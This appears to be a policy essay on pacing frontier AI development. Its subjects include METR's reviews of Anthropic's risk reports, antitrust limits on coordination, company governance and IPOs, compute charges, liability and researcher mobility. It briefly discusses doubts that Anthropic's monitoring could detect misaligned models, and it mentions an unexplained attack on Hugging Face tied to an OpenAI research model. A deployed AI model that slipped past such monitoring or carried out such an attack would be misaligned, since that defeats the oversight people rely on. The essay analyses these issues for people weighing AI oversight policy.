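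METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and found the report's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher, and examples left out of the public version made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The best argument for slowing down in METR's findings is that reassurance based on the models' limits will not last as the models improve.

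In November, METR published two more reviews, with much deeper access than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier.

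The redactions make sense in the race model, but they leave readers unable to judge the most important number. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

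Critics have questioned METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit. METR's reviews have nevertheless been blunt. In May, METR (2026) wrote that on the original evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report, which had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Still, in its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

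Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR's staff work at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish. Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better and says neither exists yet.

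### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape a dangerous equilibrium by agreement, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to hold back their next models for three months, their agreement would make customers wait longer for a better product.

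A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so Anthropic is free to delay its own models. Companies can also generally share safety research and lobby together for a law. Promises between companies about dates and capabilities would slow the race most, but they also carry the greatest legal risk. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them.

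Congress could exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Justice Department can also state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

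Any exemption would need limits, because companies could also use an agreement to slow down to keep prices high or newcomers out. Officials could attend the meetings, publish the terms and set an expiry date. A law that imposes the same limit on every company, as California's SB 27 would, avoids much of the problem because the companies are obeying the state, not making agreements with each other. Armstrong and colleagues' other suggestion, that teams merge, would also raise competition law problems, and it would leave more power with fewer companies.

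### Too small, or too convenient

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's steps are close to worthless. If Anthropic loses the ability to stop its own AI after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each generation gains 84 days. Häggström calls six generations an optimistic guess, and Gould and Bostock estimate a total delay of only 37 days. Häggström objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, without guarantees that its competitors will too. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

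Häggström is right about the size of the step. Whether Anthropic should stop depends on what would happen next. In a race between two companies, one company's withdrawal could remove most of the pressure on the other. But Anthropic has several strong competitors, some in China, and the five-team calculation suggests that its withdrawal would achieve much less by itself. Stopping might still alarm governments into acting, an effect the model cannot represent. Supporters call this strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei rejects the premise of SURA because he believes companies can build AI safely, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

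Other critics suspect self-interest, because a slowdown that binds everyone gives rivals less chance to catch up while the leader keeps selling. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage". Anthropic also has a safety reason for wanting to lead, since Amodei says the race to the top works best when the company pursuing it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

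Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of Anthropic's conduct that is hard to reconcile with wanting to slow down. It includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei replied that the compute and research spending were ordinary business from before the call for pacing, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying the release of Mythos, supporting state safety laws and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were significant sacrifices but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

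Both lists are selective, so comparing the costs of the November steps is more useful. The 14-day wait costs little in sales because it doesn't apply to customers. The pause on general releases is a better test, since a company that keeps its best model off the market gives up revenue for as long as the pause lasts, while its competitors can still sell theirs.

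## OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing: how capital shapes speed

A company that holds back a model still has to pay for its chips. Frontier developers order chips years ahead, largely with money from investors who expect a return. If this makes caution too expensive, governments might reduce haste by intervening in how developers are funded as well as regulating their models. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 both left public records of what investors can demand from a developer and who can refuse them.

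### Why developers need to keep growing

Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In its October filing, the company disclosed $417 billion of future leases alone, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, or nearly $1.4 billion a week. About $8 billion would fall due during a six-week training delay like the one Anthropic announced in November. The company can use the chips to serve customers during a delay, but only if enough customers want the models it already has.

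Over a longer period, the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 13 years to take in $900 billion, even if it had no other expenses. Customers can switch to a rival with a better model, so a developer with large fixed costs has a strong reason to stay at the frontier.

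Some funding also depends directly on expansion. The chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. AMD paid half at the listing, and the rest depends on those milestones. Other investors need a reason to expect growth. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic uses the filing to tell them that its core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. That message is in tension with Amodei's proposed waiting period.

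Shareholders have a further reason to favour speed. They share in the profits if a gamble succeeds, but can lose only what they invested if it fails. Other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Anthropic is under little immediate financial pressure to hurry, though. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Together these would cover its commitments for three and a half years at the current rate, even with no revenue. If Anthropic hurries in 2027, it will be because of what it hopes to earn later or what it fears from rivals, not because it is short of cash.

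### OpenAI: from capped profits to unlimited returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a limit on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

A limit that high would hardly have affected ordinary business decisions. It mattered in the extreme case where OpenAI built an AI that transformed the economy. Investors who had reached their cap would then have gained nothing more from moving faster, when mistakes could be most dangerous.

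Investors wanted normal shares. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion on terms that let it cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had first planned to remove the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its charter, and removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% and Microsoft about 27%.

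OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the new form as one in which the mission and commercial success "advance together". The more useful question is what happens when they conflict. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object:

- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
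- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can observe its meetings.

On paper, the nonprofit can overrule every investor, but its control has two weaknesses. First, the conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company may also be running it. Second, although the committee oversees development as well as deployment, the strongest power listed in the conditions is to stop a release. That power would not have stopped the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release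 it.

The nonprofit's board used its power once under the old structure, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave. This is an imperfect test because the board had not cited a specific safety risk, but it shows that legal control can fail if an investor is ready to hire everyone who objects.

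When the restructuring was completed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is no public record of the safety committee halting a release against investors' wishes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". The attorneys general may be the stronger check, since OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance and investors cannot remove an attorney general.

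OpenAI may face public shareholders too. In June 2026 it said that it had confidentially filed for a listing but that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### Anthropic: shareholders with little say

Anthropic's public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised about $81 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders (Anthropic (2026)). The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing, which brought the public sale to about $93.5 billion. A separate sale to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, added $26 billion, but $12.5 billion of that was money Google and AMD had already promised and now invested early.

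For all this money, the buyers received almost no control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
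| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can normally choose all of them. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no general vote. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days.

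Founder control is common among technology companies, but Anthropic's trust is unusual. It can elect and remove a majority of the board, and Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The directors it elects could vote to delay a model even if every investor wanted it released. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees objected to a training run, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which could take longer than the run.

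Anthropic's directors also have a weaker duty than OpenAI's. They must "balance" shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests at all on questions of safety. However, the body that chooses Anthropic's directors is more independent than OpenAI's.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Before the listing, the charter gave other shareholders no such power, but loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, suspects that the trust agreement contains a way to dissolve the trust. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how secure the trust is.

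The trust has appointed directors, including Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. There is no public record of the trust, or the directors it chose, overruling investors on safety. Anthropic's managers announced the company's recent delays themselves. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity.

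The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan as saying that the founders' share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. It probably does, but founders can also want to move fast, because of competition, ambition or conviction, and then only the trust's directors can slow them down. The listing has therefore left Anthropic better protected against impatient shareholders than against its own leaders.

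### How markets reacted to talk of slowing down

Chip shares fell on 14 September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Nvidia lost 3.4%, or $177 billion in market value, and ASML lost 7.3%, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it.

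Anthropic's own shares rose on 30 November, the day it announced its training delay and 14-day wait. Neither day is good evidence that chipmakers lose from caution or that investors reward a careful developer. The first claim is still plausible, because slower development could mean fewer orders for chips.

Nvidia's shares often move this much. They rose 8.7% on 27 August, after the company forecast strong growth, and fell about 5% in the four trading days before 14 September. The size of the market's fall on 14 September also depends on the time of measurement. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports a 1% fall in the Nasdaq, which closed down about half that.

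Anthropic's shares are even harder to interpret, because they had been trading for less than two weeks. They closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, the Associated Press reported, and lost about 8% on their second. On 30 November, investors were also reacting to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on capability. Some may have bought because they took Anthropic's caution as a sign that its next model was very powerful. A proper study would compare many such announcements, subtract the movement of the whole market, and check whether the remaining price change was larger than on ordinary days, though this would still measure expected profits rather than safety.

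### Screening investment in Chinese AI

The United States already restricts some investment for security reasons. Since January 2025, under a 2023 executive order, the Treasury has banned Americans from making many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is 10^24 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The ban also covers AI intended for military use or mass surveillance, whatever the compute used. Investors must notify the Treasury of many other deals if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules.

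Like the EU's, these thresholds can be too high to cover efficient models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so developing it would have required an American investor to notify the Treasury but would not by itself have triggered the ban. The programme also generally exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy stock in Alibaba.

China has plenty of capital, and DeepSeek built its early models with money from a Chinese hedge fund. The order's supporters are therefore at least as worried about what comes with American money, such as business contacts, managerial help and access to skilled people. That is a reasonable case for screening, but screening, like the licensing of chip exports, might slow a rival without requiring any developer to be more careful.

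### Charging for compute

A government could also charge developers for compute, much as carbon markets charge factories for emissions, though this is still only a proposal. It could tax each FLOP, which fixes the price and lets companies decide how much to use, or issue a limited number of tradable permits, which fixes the total and lets the market set the price. Neither requires an official to judge whether a particular model is safe.

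The comparison with carbon is flawed because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas the effect of a FLOP depends on its use. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour may reduce risk, while making it a better hacker may increase it, and a flat charge on compute makes both more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out when such a charge would still help.

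In their model, companies compete to develop an AI and divide the compute they buy between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α show how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. The exponent θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety is measured as odds, so a company with s = 4 has a 4 in 5 chance of not causing a disaster. The better a company performs relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss.

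For two identical companies, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β

A higher price discourages spending on both safety and performance. Less safety work makes disaster more likely, but if θ is positive, a weaker system is also easier to make safe. If θ is large enough, the second effect outweighs the first, so a company may buy less compute for safety and still be more likely to achieve a safe outcome.

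In this example with invented numbers, two companies each start with an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 64%. Both α and β are 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. A charge then leads each company to cut both kinds of compute to a quarter, which halves performance and multiplies the odds of safety by (1/4)^(0.5 − 0.5θ).

| θ | Odds multiplied by | Each company safe | Neither causes a disaster |
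|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 74% | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 2 | 89% | 79% |

So the same charge makes disaster more likely in the first row and less likely in the last. The illustration keeps the split between safety and performance fixed, but companies in the full model can change it.

No one knows which row is closest to reality, because researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited. That is some reason to suspect a high θ, but it is far from a measurement. Charging only for compute used for performance should help whenever θ is above zero, but companies would then have the same reason to mislabel projects as they would under a compute cap.

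### Liability and insurance

Governments can make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of charging them for compute. In the United States this depends mostly on ordinary negligence law. The European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for damage caused by a product, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

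Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the developer is worth. A company worth $1 trillion might run a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

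Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer responsible for the full amount would charge at least $10 billion a year, but much less if the company took the precaution. An uninsurable company could not train or sell its model, so the insurer would in effect decide who may proceed. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion, so insurance would work only for smaller disasters. Insurers would also need to estimate the risk with almost no data on past losses.

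The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But it also caps the industry's liability, which undermines the system's purpose if the worst accidents matter most.

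Neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to buy insurance of this kind, and some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If many insurers use them, customers may demand better guarantees from developers, but businesses may also go uninsured.

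### Entrenchment and money abroad

Critics object that making AI development more expensive protects the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic can pay a compute charge from the $117 billion it has just raised, while a newcomer would have to raise the money first. Large companies could also buy up permits to keep rivals out. A limit on new investment would be worse, because it would restrict newcomers' funding but not the cash incumbents already have.

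A government could exempt small developers, or give each one a free allowance. That would protect most start-ups and universities, but not a company trying to reach the frontier. Supporters can rightly answer that few companies could reach it anyway when one year's commitments at Anthropic come to $70.7 billion, so a modest charge would add little to the existing barrier. That would do little to reassure people who already think AI is too concentrated.

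In Jensen and colleagues' model, surprisingly, concentration can be safer. If one company gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can win while devoting plenty of resources to safety, and the modelled chance of disaster falls towards zero. But a small subsidy can raise that chance by intensifying the race, and so can subsidising a company only slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals. The model also leaves out the danger that a company with no serious competitors might misuse its power.

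The other objection is that investors who cannot fund an American developer, or who expect lower returns because of a compute charge, may back a foreign one. But developers need chips to train a model, and export controls limit what a Chinese developer can buy. The objection is stronger for friendly countries with cheap energy and easier access to American chips. A government could charge foreign developers that sell models in its market, much as the EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement. That would reduce the advantage of moving, though a foreign developer that kept its best model for internal use would still pay nothing.

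## The AI employees' letter: what control of talent can do

A developer with money and chips still needs people who know how to train a model. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand of these people published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for slowing progress across the whole frontier. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

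Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, so it was hardly a revolt against management. The signatories neither asked any company to slow down nor threatened to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some individuals went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

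The letter had more influence on the debate than on policy. In reply, Lifland and colleagues wrote their plan for pacing American companies in about a week. OpenAI responded that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The administration signed the voluntary White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight at six AI companies, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House came closest to granting the letter's request when it took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

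### One resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he was worried about recursive self-improvement and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed.

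Coxon had been there for only four months and left two months before his first shares vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their proposals included a select committee, a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. But the House had only four more days in session before the election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. In the Senate, negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of a developer's precautions and send in government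 auditors, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, 2026). President Trump said existing powers were enough, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month. New York's City Council, which was considering its own package of AI bills, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

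The effect on companies is harder to establish. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The timing suggests that Coxon added to the pressure. But Amodei did not give the resignation as a reason, and the promise to admit embedded evaluators probably took longer than four days to prepare. Coxon clearly got lawmakers' attention, but there is no record of a law or company policy that exists because of him.

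### Refusing to do the work

Employees have more direct power when they refuse to do particular work. The best-known precedent is at Google, which in 2017 began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

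Google could grant this demand by itself, and the contract was tiny compared with its revenue. The protest hardly affected the Pentagon, because Palantir and other contractors took over the work. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025. Employees had less success in 2024, when Google fired about 50 of them after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow its AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said it had kept similar limits.

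Slowing frontier AI development is a much bigger demand, and no employer can grant it alone. The Sherman Act makes it risky for OpenAI and Anthropic to agree to delay their models, but American antitrust law largely exempts workers who act collectively over their conditions of employment. Researchers at several companies might therefore be able to jointly refuse to work on, for example, a model that trains its successor without supervision. Nobody has tested this, and a court might decide that such a refusal wasn't really a dispute about working conditions. The exemption is also weaker if workers act jointly with employers, so a boycott would be legally safer if chief executives didn't help organise it.

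Staff can also use their power against caution. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and many of them expected to sell shares at a high price. Researchers with valuable equity lose money if their company falls behind, and few are likely to give up as much as Coxon did.

Individual resignations put less pressure on a company, because it can usually hire someone else, and resignations may do harm if the most cautious people leave first. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded his team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Other departures created competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. In Armstrong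 and colleagues' race model, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely, even if its founders had good reasons to leave.

AI is also weakening the threat. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI doubles what each researcher gets done, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company could lose half its researchers and still work about as fast as it did without AI, although people who are good at choosing experiments may become harder to replace for a while. Once a company can automate all of its research, a strike will hardly slow it down, so employees have more bargaining power now than they will later.

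### Where researchers train and work

Governments can try to influence where researchers go, and judging by the data, the United States has the most to lose. The think tank MacroPolo recorded where researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2022 took their first degrees and where they worked.

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
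| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% |

China now trains far more of these researchers than the United States does and keeps a growing number of them. The sample may miss the best people at frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Chinese researchers who move to America tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek depends much less on foreign training. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Tighter American visa rules would therefore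 have little effect on DeepSeek's existing team, but could deprive American companies of people they have relied on for years.

Pay influences these choices, but less than headlines suggest. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and several turned them down. That year SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks public career profiles, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. The profiles don't show why people moved. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have attracted some of them, but its rapid growth may have too.

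### Visas, travel and non-competes

Both governments already try to steer researchers. The H-1B in the table below is the main American visa for skilled workers.

| Country | Since | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| US | June 2020 | Bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military |
| US | October 2022 | Requires a licence for Americans who help make advanced chips in China |
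| US | September 2025 | Charges employers $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, for twelve months unless extended |
| US | February 2026 | Gives better-paid applicants more chances in the H-1B lottery |
| China | 2008 | Lets employers enforce non-compete clauses for up to two years, if they pay for it |
| China | Early 2025 | Advises leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the US, according to press reports |
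| China | October 2025 | Offers a visa to young science and technology workers who have no job offer |

A frontier company can easily afford the American visa fee of $100,000 for a researcher who earns millions, but a university or a small safety organisation may not be able to. The lottery rule uses pay as a proxy for skill because skill is hard to measure. But pay reflects how much employers want someone, and officials can't tell from it whether that person will make AI safer or more dangerous. Companies can also hire abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals short of H-1B visas expanded their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China.

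The 2022 chip rule had a quicker effect. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule worked because few people have the necessary skills and their employers had a lot to lose by disobeying. Most work on AI models falls outside the rule, so an American can generally take a job with a Chinese AI developer. Taiwan has gone further in restricting foreign rivals, and in 2021 it told recruiters to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China.

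Non-compete clauses bar people who leave a company from joining a competitor for a set period. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. Even without a federal ban, California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce them. Researchers there can leave a careless company for a careful one, but they also take ideas with them, which helps rivals catch up. Requiring longer gaps between jobs would slow the spread of ideas but also make it more expensive to quit in protest.

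Apart from that, none of these measures does much to slow the frontier. Like chip export controls, they mainly affect which country leads.

### Whistleblowers and secrecy

Employees can make AI development less secret even if they can't slow it down. A company can mislabel a research project in its records, but the people working on the project know what it is. Lifland and colleagues suggest that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify a limit on compute if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though they would still prefer auditors.

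Resignations can therefore also reduce the chance that anyone reports a violation. Suppose 100 employees know that their company is breaking the limit. Ten of them each have a 20% chance of reporting it, and the other 90 will keep quiet. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If eight of the ten have already resigned in protest, the chance falls to 36%.

Federal law offers these employees only partial protection. It protects staff of listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November, when they report securities fraud, and no company may use a contract to stop someone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission. These rules would help an employee whose company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but not one whose company was openly taking a reckless risk. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence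 to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not people who tell a journalist. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect employees who report serious dangers from AI, even when no law has been broken.

Whistleblower protection varies by state. California's SB 53 offers narrow protection that would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining and not on safety incidents. New York's labour law protects any employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the danger is illegal, though far more frontier researchers work in California.

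Contracts have silenced people too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn", which called on companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

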